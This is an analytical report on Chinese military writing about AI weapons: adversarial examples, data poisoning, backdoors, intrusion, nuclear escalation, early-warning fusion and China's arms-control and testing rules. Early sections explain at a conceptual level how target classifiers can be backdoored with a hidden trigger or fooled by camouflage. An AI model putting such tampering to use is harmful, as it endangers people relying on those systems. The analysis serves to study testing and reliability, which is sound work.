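The arithmetic also holds only if nobody is trying to make the drone fail, and in war the enemy chooses many of the conditions. If one in a thousand arrangements of net and shadow makes the drone overlook a launcher, the failure rate in random trials is 0.1%. If the enemy finds that arrangement and copies it onto every launcher, the rate approaches 100%.

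Zeng wrote that neural networks trained on too little data generalize poorly and remain vulnerable to adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to cause errors. A classifier in effect draws boundaries between groups of pictures. A small training set only loosely determines where a boundary falls, so it may run very close to ordinary pictures of launchers, and a small change that a person would ignore can push a picture across it. More data would help but would not remove the problem, since researchers have also fooled models trained on millions of images.

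Camouflage is an older method and needs no knowledge of the software. Writing in 2021 about air-to-surface weapons, Chen Weijun, Zou Qing and Tu Weijun worried that false targets and camouflage could defeat China's own electro-optical sensors. They also described how hard it is to tell military from civilian ships in crowded waters. A camouflage net that fools one drone will probably fool every drone running the same software, whereas it may fool some human gunners and not others.

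Chen Xi, Ge Tengfei and Song Daoqing warned in 2021 that data poisoning could even make a system unusable. Du Jin, and separately Wu Xiaolong, Shi Shaozhu and Xia Liangbin, observed that the more data an army holds, the harder they are to protect. This conflicts with the remedy for scattered records, which is to pool them. If the PLA gathered its pictures into one shared archive, every service could train on them, but one poisoned batch could damage every service's software.

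A backdoor is a subtler form of tampering, in which the attacker trains the model to behave normally except when a chosen signal appears. For example, the model might answer "civilian" whenever a vehicle has a particular stripe on its roof. Ordinary trials would almost never include the stripe, so the drone could pass all 3,000. The PLA Army Research Institute's framework for rating vulnerabilities, by Xie Tian and colleagues, appears from its title to cover only how to evaluate defences against backdoors. It is still one of the clearest signs that PLA researchers are working on tests as well as asking for them.

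An intruder in the network may not need to fool the model. Zhang Huang and Du Yanyun cited the 2011 cyberattack on the systems of American Predator and Reaper drones at Creech Air Force Base in Nevada as proof that even the most advanced armed forces are exposed. They said that network paralysis, algorithm tampering and data destruction are all hard to prevent. Wei Chaohui and co-authors, who wrote about intelligent missiles, feared that an attacker could take control of the computers that process a weapon's information. Zhang Xiaojun pointed out that defenders may not know whether an enemy is already inside. A commander who suspects an intrusion but cannot confirm it has to decide whether to switch the system off without knowing if it is compromised.

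The remedies for intrusion also have limits. Several authors recommend "zero-trust" networks, in which every user and device must prove its right to each piece of data every time it seeks access. That makes theft and tampering harder, but it can also slow the data sharing that other authors want. Gao Zilong and colleagues propose blockchain, a chain of linked records in which later changes are easy to detect. Blockchain would reveal that someone had altered a picture after it entered the archive, but not that the picture was already false when it arrived.

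Sun argues that the fog of war has thickened despite more sensors, because true and false intelligence arrive mixed together. He proposes using AI to filter and combine the data so that the commander can see the pattern. This may help with the volume, but a filter trained on contaminated examples could remove true reports and keep false ones. Sun also mentions hacking as a risk but does not connect it to the filter.

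He blames hallucinations on the uneven quality of the internet text used to train language models. Cleaner text would probably reduce the errors, but it would not eliminate them, because a language model produces a plausible continuation whether or not its training data contained the facts.

Sun's plan for large models creates another target. Because the models are too bulky for a mobile headquarters, he would keep them in data centres and give commanders a light front end that connects to them. The headquarters would be smaller and easier to hide, but it would lose the model if an enemy cut the link or destroyed the centre, a danger that Kang Ruizhi and Li Shengjie of the PLA Army Engineering University raised in 2025. By Sun's account, there has been no substantive breakthrough yet in military large models for command, so the PLA still has time to design around the problem.

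### Turning the same weaknesses on an enemy

Some of the same writers see these faults as opportunities. Sun calls for theories, tactics and weapons for operations against AI, so that China can win by "breaking intelligence" (破智). He reasons that every military technology has produced its counter, as the spear produced the shield. Sun cites Kang and Li's essay on anti-AI operations, so the two calls may have a common origin. His essay is general and gives no technical method.

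In PLA Daily, Yang Kai and Gao Qinglong gave older, more concrete examples of deception. They cited public accounts that Iran had used electronic deception to capture an American RQ-170 stealth drone in December 2011. They also described the Bekaa Valley in 1982, where Israel sent drones to lure Syrian radar crews into switching on their sets. Israeli missiles then homed in on the radar signals, and Israel destroyed more than ten air-defence sites that Syria had spent over a decade building. The Syrian crews were human, but the same trick might work on an automatic radar that reacted to every apparent aircraft, and work faster.

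Yang and Gao also suggest breaking up a drone swarm by attacking its carrier aircraft, communication nodes and data links. This is probably more dependable than using adversarial examples, because an army can often locate a transmitter without knowing anything about the enemy's model. Designing a pattern that fools a specific classifier usually requires a copy of the software or a good substitute.

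Jia Zifang and Wang Dong wrote approvingly in 2020 that China's hypersonic missiles are effective partly because they reflect little radar energy, fly relatively flat paths and give off a small infrared signature, which can confuse American radars and satellites. Chen Weijun and co-authors worried that false targets and camouflage could confuse Chinese sensors. Together the two articles suggest that Chinese specialists see deception as a problem for both sides.

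Research on fooling American classifiers could improve the PLA's own testing, because the same methods can be used to test Chinese classifiers. A unit that had learned to hide a launcher from foreign software could set a much harder test than an ordinary exercise. But it would also have good reason to keep the method secret, and a supplier that didn't know about it would keep testing its drones against launchers that weren't hidden.

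## Chinese strategists on escalation and nuclear deterrence

While engineers ask whether a single drone or missile seeker will work, strategists ask what happens in a crisis when both sides have thousands of such systems. Some strategists fear the systems that work as much as those that fail. These arguments may be rare in military engineering journals, but Chinese scholars of international relations have been publishing them for years. Civilian academics have set them out most fully, so their articles show what Chinese specialists think but give only indirect evidence of what PLA planners think.

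The strategists in this section judge military AI by its effect on strategic stability. Ding Yi and Jiang Tianjiao (2025), two Shanghai academics, divide this into crisis stability and arms race stability in *美国军备人工智能化对中美战略稳定的冲击* ("The impact of AI in American armaments on China-US strategic stability"). Crisis stability is high when neither side would gain much by launching nuclear weapons first. Arms race stability is high when one side's new weapons don't push the other to build more. Ding and Jiang think American military AI damages both.

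### Decisions at machine speed

The first fear is that war will move too fast for leaders to control. In *人工智能军事化的挑战及中美合作应对探讨* ("The challenges of military AI and how China and the United States might respond together", 2021), Zhu Rongsheng of Tsinghua University describes how each army hands more tasks to machines for fear of reacting more slowly than the other. The crisis then escalates at a pace neither government chose. Zhu cites an American war game in which China and the United States both deployed large numbers of unmanned systems in East Asia. The players had little communication on a fast-moving battlefield, lost control of the crisis and ended up in a local war. One game shows that experienced people can start such a war unintentionally, but not how likely that is.

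Ding and Jiang explain why requiring an officer's approval may not slow the software down. American policy keeps a human "in the loop" for any decision to use nuclear weapons, but they expect that human to depend on the software, partly for lack of time. They report that a team at Carnegie Mellon University cut a decision process from about 20 minutes to 20 seconds. In 20 seconds an officer can read a recommendation but cannot telephone the unit that supplied the data. Another reason is that operators may trust the software too readily. Operators of Lavender, an Israeli system that proposed targets in Gaza, told journalists that they did little except approve its choices. In June 2026 a *PLA Daily* writer described the same danger arising differently, when flattering software wore down a commander's judgment.

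Jia Zifang of China Foreign Affairs University and Wang Dong of Peking University see the same speed as an advantage. In *人工智能技术对战争形态的影响及其战略意义* ("The effect of AI on the form of war and its strategic significance", 2020), they write that a side can make its opponent's whole system collapse by observing, deciding and acting much faster. They call the pilot's reaction time the weak link in air combat. The two positions can be reconciled, because an air force could automate a dogfight while its government kept the launch decision slow. This becomes a problem if the dogfight destroys something that the launch decision depends on.

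### How a mistake could spread

Ding and Jiang name four problems that could lead AI in nuclear decision-making to misread a crisis. It would have very little data to learn from, since no two nuclear powers have fought a nuclear war. It might not recognize that an attack on a base holding both conventional and nuclear missiles was aimed only at the conventional ones. An enemy could feed it false radar signals. Finally, American developers might build in an assumption that China is hostile, which would make the software's advice more aggressive. Ding and Jiang raise this last problem only for the United States, but software trained on Chinese assessments of American intentions would reflect those assessments too.

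The second fault can cause a war even if every machine works. Jia and Wang quote an example by Zhao Tong and Li Bin, two Chinese arms control specialists, in which the United States sends unmanned underwater vehicles to follow China's attack submarines, which carry no nuclear missiles. The same vehicles could follow the submarines that do. Beijing cannot tell which submarines Washington is after, fears for its sea-based deterrent and responds with force. Washington, which meant to threaten only the attack submarines, takes the response for an unprovoked attack. Better target recognition would not help, because the misunderstanding is about intentions.

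Jiang makes a similar argument about space and computer networks in a policy brief of May 2026. Satellite internet services such as Starlink connect the two domains, so a cyberattack on a satellite or its ground station could also disable part of a nuclear command system. The victim may be unable to identify the attacker. *Chinese Perspectives on Arms Control and Strategic Stability in Emerging Technologies*, a summary by APLN, which published the brief, adds Jiang's view that AI makes this worse by overwhelming traditional defences and leaving less time to respond in a crisis.

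PLA-affiliated authors, including Zhang Huang and Du Yanyun, have also written about errors. A survey of Chinese writing, published in the American law and security outlet Lawfare, quotes experts who fear that unexplained AI behaviour could weaken nuclear command and raise the risk of accidental nuclear conflict. Others, some also affiliated with the PLA, think autonomous weapons might push the two sides in a crisis toward "infinite escalation".

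### Cheaper force, used more often

Unmanned weapons may also make governments more willing to use force in the first place, as Huang Zhong of Guangdong University of Foreign Studies argues in *智能武器：国际权力斗争的新动力* ("Intelligent weapons: a new impetus for international power struggle", 2020). Huang believes that casualties and cost have restrained Western governments since the Second World War and that drones reduce both. One person can already direct several hundred drones, and Huang expects weak states to face more intervention as a result.

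But Huang also thinks that each incident with an unmanned system is less dangerous. The collision of an American spy plane with a Chinese fighter in 2001 killed the Chinese pilot and caused a diplomatic crisis. China's capture of an American underwater drone in 2016 did far less damage to relations. If a drone incident is one-tenth as likely to escalate as one with a crew, then 20 times as many incidents would double the total risk, and five times as many would halve it. Neither Huang nor anyone else in this debate gives figures for either quantity, so whether the total risk rises or falls is a guess.

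### Finding the launchers

The sharpest disagreement is over whether AI can find hidden nuclear weapons. China has pledged not to use nuclear weapons first, so its deterrent depends on the missiles that would survive an attack. Ding and Jiang argue that AI would help the United States find, follow and destroy Chinese missile bases and submarines, and would strengthen American missile defence against any missiles that survived. They say this would increase the American incentive to strike first.

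The number of Chinese mobile launchers that would survive a first strike depends heavily on how well the attacker can find them. Suppose, as an invented example, that China has 100 launchers with one missile each. If the attacker has a 50% chance of finding and destroying each launcher, 50 survive on average. If the chance is 95%, five survive. If China then fires all its surviving missiles and missile defence stops half of them, an average of 25 get through in the first case and 2.5 in the second.

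| Launchers before the attack | Chance of losing each one | Average number surviving | Average number of missiles that get through |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.5 | 50 | 25 |
| 100 | 0.95 | 5 | 2.5 |
| 1,000 | 0.95 | 50 | 25 |

After the enemy's search improves, a country with 1,000 launchers could still have as many survivors as a country with 100 would have had before. If each launcher has a 95% chance of being destroyed, the smaller country keeps five on average, but there is about a 12% chance that two or fewer survive and a 0.6% chance that none do. With 1,000 launchers, the chance that two or fewer survive is practically zero. A small arsenal is therefore more vulnerable to any advance in surveillance, and its owner has more reason to build new missiles or launch early.

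Jia and Wang deny that p can rise so far, mostly on grounds of physics and geography. Software can only interpret signals that a sensor has received. Drones with conventional warheads cannot break hardened silos or cover all the tunnels and valleys in China's interior where launchers hide, and no navy has enough underwater drones to find every missile submarine in an ocean. Drones would also struggle to intercept missiles, because a missile is vulnerable to them only while its engines burn, deep inside its owner's territory. The point about sensors also applies to hypersonic missiles, if these stay hidden from American radars and satellites.

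Breaking p into steps shows where the two sides differ. The attacker has to find a launcher, track it until a weapon arrives, and destroy it. If each step succeeds 90% of the time, p is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 0.73, and 27 of 100 launchers survive. For p to reach 0.95, each step has to succeed more than 98% of the time. AI can help with finding and tracking when there is a signal to work on, but it helps much less with destroying a launcher inside a mountain. If that last step succeeds at most 90% of the time, at least ten launchers survive even if finding and tracking never fail. Neither paper gives the number of surviving launchers needed to deter an attack.

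The evidence for Ding and Jiang's side is mostly about American intentions. They cite reports that stealth drones dropped sensors to map the movements of mobile missiles, and that the Pentagon was using AI to predict missile launches. They also cite University of Missouri researchers who trained software to pick out suspected Chinese air-defence sites in satellite images. Zhu uses the same research as an example of AI that recognises nuclear missile silos, but the paper's title refers to surface-to-air missile sites. Satellites can photograph these prepared positions repeatedly, and software that finds them may still miss a launcher that hides in a tunnel and drives out at night.

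Jia and Wang make a weak argument of their own. They cite 2019 figures of 290 warheads for China and 6,185 for the United States, of which 1,750 were deployed, and treat China's willingness to keep its arsenal so small as proof that it considered its weapons survivable. By the same reasoning, a Chinese build-up would suggest that its leaders had become less confident of this. Ding and Jiang, writing five years later, describe such a build-up. They present efforts to hide China's forces better and the DF-41 missile, which is mobile and can carry several warheads, as responses to the American threat.

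Leaders' beliefs about p may matter more than its true value. Zhu warns that a government might wrongly conclude that AI and mobile sensors can always neutralise the enemy's retaliatory force, and then take risks that it would otherwise avoid. Such a belief would be hard to test. To be 95% confident that p is at least 0.95, an attacker would need 59 successes in a row against launchers that were really trying to hide. No one can run that trial on another country's nuclear forces in peacetime. An exercise with friendly launchers might produce 59 straight successes and create false confidence.

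Huang assumes that the search will succeed and draws the most pessimistic conclusions. A nuclear power that leads in AI would use, or threaten to use, strategic nuclear weapons to force concessions. A power that was losing an AI-driven conventional war might turn to tactical nuclear weapons, which are smaller and meant for the battlefield. Huang cites Russia, which he says relies more on such weapons because its conventional forces and AI cannot match the West's. Small nuclear states might fire first or pass weapons to others before an enemy could disarm them. Jia and Wang think that AI leaves nuclear deterrence intact, but they concede that two risks remain. The first, which is close to Huang's point about tactical weapons, is that a country whose conventional forces are in relative decline might try to compensate with nuclear weapons. The second is the mixing of conventional and nuclear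 forces that makes underwater drones ambiguous.

They are more optimistic about conventional war. China and the United States can each destroy the bases, carriers, radars and command centres on which the other's forces depend. They argue that AI makes those strikes more effective without making the targets safer, so both sides have more to lose and the balance holds. They reject as obsolete in the information age the theory, which Ding and Jiang rely on, that war becomes likelier when attack is easier than defence.

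This is the least convincing part of their argument. They argue that nuclear deterrence is stable because a country that is attacked can still retaliate. They admit that mutual conventional deterrence is less stable, and that only future drone swarms might give a country a limited ability to retaliate after its main system has collapsed. Until then, a side that expects to lose its radars and airfields in the first hour has a good reason to strike first. Rong and Hu made the corresponding argument about artificial general intelligence in *PLA Daily*.

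### Early warning and the launch decision

A country that doubts its missiles would survive an attack can plan to fire them before the enemy's warheads land. This posture, called launch on warning, depends on detecting an attack within minutes. According to SIPRI's *Pragmatic approaches to governance at the AI nuclear nexus* (2025), AI-related threats may push a nuclear state toward it. A government that fears AI can find its launchers may therefore rely on AI to detect attacks, exposing itself to the risk of a false alarm.

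Jia and Wang say that a country with a reliable second strike does not need launch on warning. China's preparations suggest less confidence in its second strike. China's 2015 defence white paper gave priority to strategic early warning. The Jamestown Foundation's *Experts Indicate Evolving Safeguards for Early Warning Counterstrike Posture* describes a PLA effort to react faster and to merge data from different kinds of sensor. It argues that this weakens dual phenomenology, a safeguard that requires two physically different sensors to detect an attack.

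If an infrared satellite and a ground radar each give a false alarm on one day in 1,000, and their errors are independent, both will be wrong on the same day about once in a million days, or once in 2,700 years. Now suppose engineers feed both into one model, and a satellite alarm changes how the model interprets the radar data, so that the radar appears to confirm half of the satellite's false alarms. The two will then seem to agree on a false attack once in 2,000 days, or about every five and a half years. Each sensor would still pass its own tests, so finding the fault would require testing the merged system with false signals fed into one sensor at a time.

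Huang considers whether a state might go further and let a machine make the launch decision. During the Cold War both superpowers received false warnings of nuclear attack, and disaster did not follow because people checked the warnings and talked to the other side. Huang thinks that hypersonic missiles leave almost no time for such checks, and that people can no longer refuse to give a machine the decision simply on the grounds that the technology is immature. But nobody could be held responsible if the machine launched by mistake, and humanity's survival would depend on the machine. Huang does not resolve this dilemma. The claim about immaturity was premature in 2020, because a system can be very accurate on ordinary data and still fail on an event that has never happened.

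Ding and Jiang believe AI is already spreading through American nuclear forces, but some of their examples don't involve AI. These include an upgrade that gave an American nuclear command network modern data storage, and new warhead parts that help unlock the weapon and time its detonation. Their better evidence is a series of Pentagon experiments that used AI to merge data and predict the movements of submarines and missiles. Chinese authors discuss the subject with interest as well as alarm. SIPRI (2026) finds that China is pursuing AI capabilities similar to the American ones that Chinese experts criticise, and that China's nuclear posture lacks official clarity on the role of AI.

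### The 2024 statement on human control

At a meeting in Lima in November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that people should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Christopher Ford observes in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weaponry* (2026) that this addressed the danger most people think of first, which is that leaders would let a machine decide whether to start a nuclear war. The affirmation would rule out the arrangement that Huang discussed, but it does not address the other dangers that Chinese authors describe.

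RSIS (2025), a Singapore research school, points out that the statement covers the decision to use nuclear weapons but not the command, control and communications systems that inform it. Both countries have been exploring AI for those systems. Another Jamestown analysis notes that AI could process early-warning data or select targets while a person still made the final decision. A president who had ten minutes to respond to an alarm based on merged sensor data would satisfy the statement, and so would an authorized officer who approved an AI recommendation in 20 seconds.

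RSIS thought in 2025 that relations between China and the United States were too poor to realistically expect the two governments to limit AI in nuclear command. In May 2026 Xi and Donald Trump agreed in Beijing to open an intergovernmental dialogue on AI, according to the introduction to *中美人工智能发展、应用与治理* ("AI development, use and governance in China and the United States", 2026), by Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy. The introduction mentions no new nuclear commitment.

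Unofficial talks have gone further. Jiang recalls that Chinese and American experts urged their governments to address the link between cyberattacks and nuclear command, but neither government's policy reflected this. On 30 June 2026 Robin Geiss, head of the UN's disarmament research institute, told a Tsinghua audience that AI should be kept strictly out of nuclear command, a wider rule than the one Biden and Xi affirmed. He also suggested a moratorium on crossing critical technical thresholds, which scientists would define. Zhou Bo, a retired PLA senior colonel, said at the same event that China and the United States should lead in writing the rules and not wait for Europe (Yang, 2026, *US and China urged to address military AI as global rules stall*).

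### Faster deployment or more testing

If American AI threatens China's deterrent, China has a reason to field its own AI quickly, but if accidents are the main danger, it has a reason to test for longer. Chinese strategists are not clearly split between these two concerns.

| Authors | Main expectation | Advice to China | Testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ding and Jiang | American AI encourages first strikes and an arms race | Build stronger AI forces, and promote rules and talks | Strict testing as a joint commitment with the United States |
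| Jia and Wang | Conventional deterrence grows stronger, and nuclear deterrence holds | No specific policy | No proposal |
| Huang | More nuclear threats and more arms racing | Grow stronger and lead on arms control | No proposal |
| Zhu | Crises move faster than governments | Hold official and academic talks, with restraint mostly by the United States | No proposal |

Ding and Jiang want China to use AI to "overtake on the bend" and offset its military disadvantages. They also want China and the United States to promise rigorous testing and verification, to avoid immature technology and not to attack each other's nuclear AI with deceptive inputs. They ask all nuclear powers to give up launch on warning. Because they propose testing only as part of a mutual agreement, but advise China to build AI regardless, China could follow the rest of their programme without running any extra tests if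 Washington refused. The only step related to reliability that they propose China take alone is to improve its early warning, which they hope would give Chinese leaders more time and fewer false reports, but which would also make launch on warning more practical.

Jia and Wang think stronger conventional forces make war less likely. Their theory could support faster fielding, or it could support testing, since missiles and drones do not deter anyone who knows they are unreliable, but they draw neither conclusion. Some of the Chinese experts in the Lawfare survey come closest to the American worry. They warn that the race for military AI could lead some countries to deploy systems before testing them properly, and that a malfunction could then cause "uncontrolled conflict escalation". Like Rong and Hu, they do not say whether China might be one of those countries.

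Whether to field a system early or test it first depends on what happens when it fails. Suppose an enemy's surveillance has cut the expected number of surviving launchers from 50 to five, and China has a new AI system to control decoys and jamming. The system would restore the number to 50 if it worked and leave it at five if it failed. It has a 50% chance of working if fielded now without trials, so on average about 27 launchers would survive. After two years of testing it would have a 90% chance, raising the average to about 45, but until then only five would survive an attack. A worried planner would field it at once and keep testing.

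If early-warning software misses an attack, China is roughly where it would have been without the software, but a false alarm could start a nuclear war. The fear of American surveillance that justifies untested decoys would make untested warning software more dangerous, because a government that expects to lose its launchers is more likely to believe a false alarm.

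## Official positions and testing rules

Ding and Jiang want China and the United States to promise each other rigorous testing. Such a promise would build on what each government already requires of its own forces, but little of what China requires is public. The Foreign Ministry and the Ministry of National Defense publish plenty of advice on how all countries should handle military AI, but neither commands the PLA. The Central Military Commission makes the rules that bind the PLA, and state media often announce them in a few sentences.

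### Advice addressed to every country

In December 2021 China's diplomats took the Foreign Ministry's *Position Paper of the People's Republic of China on Regulating Military Applications* (2021) to a review conference of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), the treaty under which states negotiate limits on arms such as blinding lasers. The paper has eight headings, from strategic security to international cooperation, and sets out what "countries" need to do without mentioning the PLA.

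The diplomats wrote that relevant weapon systems "must be under human control", but they were less strict about stopping a weapon, asking only that "efforts must be made to ensure human suspension at any time". A drone maker could therefore fit an abort switch, show that it worked on a test range without jamming, and fairly claim to have made the effort, even if the switch might fail when an enemy jammed the drone's radio link.

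The diplomats also asked countries to "avoid the premature use of technologies that may cause serious consequences", which is as close as they came to a position on testing. They did not suggest how a government could tell whether a technology was premature. They called for better "assessment" of AI security but did not explain who should do it or what would count as a pass.

The diplomats also wrote that states should restrict "the military use of AI data". The phrase is obscure, but such a restriction would probably cause the PLA trouble if it applied at home, because Chinese weapons engineers were complaining that they had too little data to train on.

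The Foreign Ministry's *Opportunities and Challenges Posed to International Peace and Security* (2025), which China submitted to the UN that April, proposes a "testing and assessment system based on AI risk levels". It presents this as something the world should build, but the next sentence leaves countries to write their own laws "based on their national conditions". It also says that measures to reduce risk should not hinder innovation. A state could endorse all of this without changing its current trials.

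### Five traits of an unacceptable weapon

China's most specific proposal concerns lethal autonomous weapons, which CCW members have debated for more than a decade. In a July working paper, China (2022) divided autonomous weapons into unacceptable ones, which states could ban by treaty, and acceptable ones, which each state would regulate for itself. It listed five traits of an unacceptable weapon and suggested banning weapons that have all five. The table applies the traits to two examples that are not in the working paper: an ordinary anti-personnel mine, and a drone that hunts missile launchers without a radio link, using software its maker froze before delivery.

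| Trait | China's definition, condensed | Mine | Drone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lethality | Enough lethal payload, and the means to deliver it | Yes | Yes |
| Autonomy | No human intervention or control during the whole task | Yes | Yes |
| Impossibility of termination | Nobody can stop it once it has started | Yes | Yes |
| Indiscriminate killing | It kills and maims regardless of conditions, scenarios and targets | Yes | No |
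| Evolution | It learns from its surroundings and exceeds human expectations | No | No |

Neither would fall under the ban. The drone falls outside it because it looks for launchers, even if it mistakes one lorry in ten for a launcher. A high error rate makes it unreliable, but doesn't mean it kills regardless of target. A maker who feared that a weapon might meet all five conditions could also stop the software from learning after delivery, which engineers have good reasons to do anyway.

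In *Human Oversight with Chinese Characteristics* (Lieber Institute, 2026), Gerald Mako argues that this threshold leaves out a wide range of systems, many of which China is developing. He finds it unchanged in China's contributions through 2025. China's diplomats wrote that the traits "should include but not limited to" the five. Although this sounds like an offer to widen the ban, each added trait would narrow it if a weapon must have every trait on the list.

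The acceptable category is oddly strict by comparison. Weapons in it may be highly autonomous, but they must always be under human control and people must be able to suspend them at any time. Taken literally, this excludes the drone in the table and any missile that its crew cannot recall after launch. Most difficult cases therefore fit neither category, and China proposed no rule for them.

The working paper covers only weapons platforms that carry a lethal payload. The diplomats wrote that autonomy raises no humanitarian concern in a drone that only collects intelligence, because such a drone is outside the "killing chain", yet they list observation as the first link of that chain. If a reconnaissance drone reports a lorry as a launcher and a missile battery acts on the report, the error can kill the driver, just as an armed drone's error can. The definition also excludes software that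 suggests targets or plans to a headquarters, the kind that worried the *PLA Daily* writer who discussed flattering models in June 2026.

Narrow bans have the advantage that states agree to them. China's model was the CCW protocol on blinding lasers, which bans lasers meant to blind people permanently but not other military lasers. But a weapon that kills regardless of target and cannot be stopped would endanger the army that launched it, so that army would lose almost nothing by accepting a ban.

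The Red Cross has proposed banning "unpredictable" autonomous weapons and those that target people directly. Unlike China's five traits, the first ban would in effect require evidence from trials, because an army could hardly show that a weapon was predictable without testing it.

### Abstaining in New York and Geneva

China has been as careful in its votes as in its definitions. Mako reports that in November 2025, 156 states backed a UN General Assembly committee resolution urging progress toward an instrument on autonomous weapons. The United States and Russia voted against it, and China abstained. A similar resolution in October 2026 won 163 votes, with five against and nine abstentions, again including China's. French researcher Laure de Roucy-Rochegonde called China's position a "carefully cultivated ambiguity" in The Straits Times' *Russia plunges UN killer robot talks into 'procedural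 impasse'*.

Chinese delegates say they support a binding treaty "when the conditions are mature", meaning after states agree on definitions and scope. Because CCW decisions need consensus, the conditions cannot mature as long as Washington and Moscow object, and Beijing does not have to block a treaty itself.

The review conference of November 2026 ended in a compromise. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reports that governments gave their experts two years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding. UN Secretary-General António Guterres had wanted a binding treaty finished by the end of 2026. CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) attributes the weak result to opposition from big arms producers such as the United States and Russia, and does not name China among them. The American government has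 opposed new rules more openly than the Chinese government has, but a country's vote on a treaty does not show how it tests its drones.

In 2020 Long Kun and Xu Nengwu, of the PLA's National University of Defense Technology, advised China to join arms-control talks on military AI while speeding up its own development. A narrow ban would let it do both. There is no evidence here that the diplomats followed this advice, and the foreign ministry may have reached the same position on its own. But the two academics saw no contradiction between the talks and the build-up, so China's presence at the talks is poor evidence that it is holding back.

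### What "control" means in Chinese

All of these documents depend on the word "control", and the defence ministry's statement of 11 March 2026 shows how much can change in translation. Asked about American use of AI against Venezuela and Iran, ministry spokesman Jiang Bin said, in the ministry's English text, that "all relevant weapon systems must be put under human control". Foreign outlets, including TRT World, quoted those words.

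The Chinese text has no such clause. It reads 人工智能军事应用应坚持由人主导, roughly "military applications of AI should remain led by people". The translators may have added a familiar phrase, since nearly the same English words appear in the 2021 and 2025 papers, so the omission is weak evidence of a change in policy. Still, Chinese readers saw a looser standard, under which an officer who plans a mission and launches a drone can claim to have led its use even if nobody can call the drone back.

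The word for losing control, 失控, is just as loosely defined. In Tsinghua CISS's *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part II)* (2025), Li Qiang, who directs a military law institute at the China University of Political Science and Law, reports that Chinese literature has no established definition of the term for AI. In ordinary Chinese, it means failing to master something and keep it within bounds. Li proposes calling an AI system out of control if it does not operate toward the goals people intended, or if people cannot effectively supervise it and intervene.

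Only the second half of Li's definition matches what English speakers usually mean by "loss of control". Under the first half, a drone that mistakes a lorry for a launcher is arguably out of control even if its operator notices and recalls it in time. English-language specialists would call that a reliability problem. Li also notes that a Chinese AI safety framework uses 失控 when terrorists learn from a model how to build chemical or nuclear weapons. In that case the knowledge is out of control, although the model does what its user asks.

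A Chinese officer who warns of 失控 may therefore be asking for better target recognition, a better abort switch or tighter limits on access to a model. Always translating the term as "loss of control" makes Chinese military writers seem more worried about runaway machines than they are. Jiang's use is clearer because he went on to mention *The Terminator*.

Li also borrows two tests that lawyers use to decide whether a state is responsible for the acts of an armed group. A state has "overall control" if it equips and finances the group and helps plan its operations. It has "effective control" over particular acts only if it gave direct orders for them. A brigade that prepared a drone swarm and planned its attack would meet the first test. The second would require an order for each strike. Chinese diplomats have not specified which degree of control they mean, but Mako thinks their wording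 better describes a supervisor who watches the system and can intervene than an officer who approves every target.

Other governments benefit from the same vagueness. Zhu, Qiao-Franco and Su (2023) interviewed delegates 21 times and sat in on six sessions of the UN talks for *致命性自主武器全球治理中"人类控制"的联盟政治* ("The alliance politics of 'human control' in governing lethal autonomous weapons"). They found that the vagueness of "human control" gave each side room to explain its own position. American delegates at first preferred "human judgment" and argued that no fixed level of it suits every weapon. A group of 13 developing countries wanted legal rules requiring weapons to be predictable, reliable and explainable enough for people to control.

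Zhu and colleagues describe the major powers' commitments to human control as a "declaratory posture" (宣示姿态), and they list China's 2021 paper alongside NATO's AI strategy and a Pentagon document on responsible AI. They also warn that military competition may push armies to deploy AI that is not yet safe or stable, which could then fail on a complex battlefield. The warning is about major powers in general, and they do not exempt China.

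### The PLA's own rules

China has a regulation on testing military equipment. CGTN's *Xi signs order to promulgate regulations on military equipment experiment, assessment* (2022) reports that it has 56 articles in 11 chapters and took effect on 10 February 2022. Grevatt (2022), of the defence publisher Janes, gives the same date for Xi's signature and translates the title as "Regulations on the Test and Appraisal of Military Equipment". Both relied on Xinhua, the state news agency, so they are not independent sources.

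The regulation covers the "basic tasks, contents and management mechanisms" of testing and is the fundamental rule for the work. In 2021, the American commission on AI doubted that China had a process for reviewing autonomous weapons. A testing process does exist, at least for Chinese equipment in general. CGTN's three-sentence notice does not name the stages, the offices that approve each stage or the units that run the trials. It does not mention AI either, but a notice that short could easily omit a chapter on AI, so the regulation may still cover it.

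The full text does not appear to be public. Without it, outsiders cannot check several points that would decide how strict the testing of an AI weapon is:

- what error rate the weapon may have and still pass;
- whether the testers answer to the office that wants the weapon, or to its maker;
- whether an opposing team tries to deceive the weapon during trials;
- whether a software update after delivery sends the weapon back for new trials.

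Other parts of the rulebook are just as opaque. Xi approved revised regulations on equipment research that took effect on 1 March 2025. Their 49 articles cover matters such as quality control, costs, acceptance and secrecy, according to China Daily's *Xi signs order to promulgate revised regulations on military equipment research* (2025). The stated aim is high-quality, efficient, low-cost work. When Xi signed separate rules on ordering equipment, Janes's Cranny-Evans, Cociani and Dominguez wrote in *China introduces new military equipment procurement regulations* that "very few details have emerged" of their contents.

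GJB 3677B-2023, a national military standard, sets out how the PLA inspects and accepts equipment. The inspectors are military representatives, whom the PLA assigns to oversee its suppliers. A bureau of these representatives in Chongqing drafted the standard, on a proposal from the office that supervises contracts in the Central Military Commission's Equipment Development Department. The new version replaced earlier ones going back to 1997. It simplified the procedure and dropped a category of equipment that the PLA had let others inspect on its behalf.

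The standard's scope and list of related documents contain nothing on AI. The related documents deal with batches, inspection, contracts and statistical quality control. These tools suit hardware, where faults differ from one item to the next. If 5 drones in a batch of 100 have a cracked wing joint, an inspector who picks 20 at random has a 68% chance of finding at least one of them. But if the software in all 100 fails on lorries under painted nets, the inspector could fly every drone over an open range and find nothing, because the fault is in the design and only a netted lorry would reveal it.

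Acceptance inspection is meant to confirm that each delivered drone matches the approved product, not to find such faults. Testing with the netted lorry therefore belongs in the earlier trials, which the 2022 regulation governs. The PLA may also have standards for AI or unmanned systems that are secret or circulate only among suppliers, so the existence of one general standard doesn't show that it lacks them.

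As a party to Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, China is also obliged to review whether new weapons are lawful. To judge whether a drone can distinguish soldiers from civilians, the lawyers doing the review would need test results showing how often it confuses the two. Mako finds that Beijing offers "precious little visibility" into its reviews, and adds that other major powers also share little about the autonomous weapons they are building.

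### Whether the rules answer the engineers

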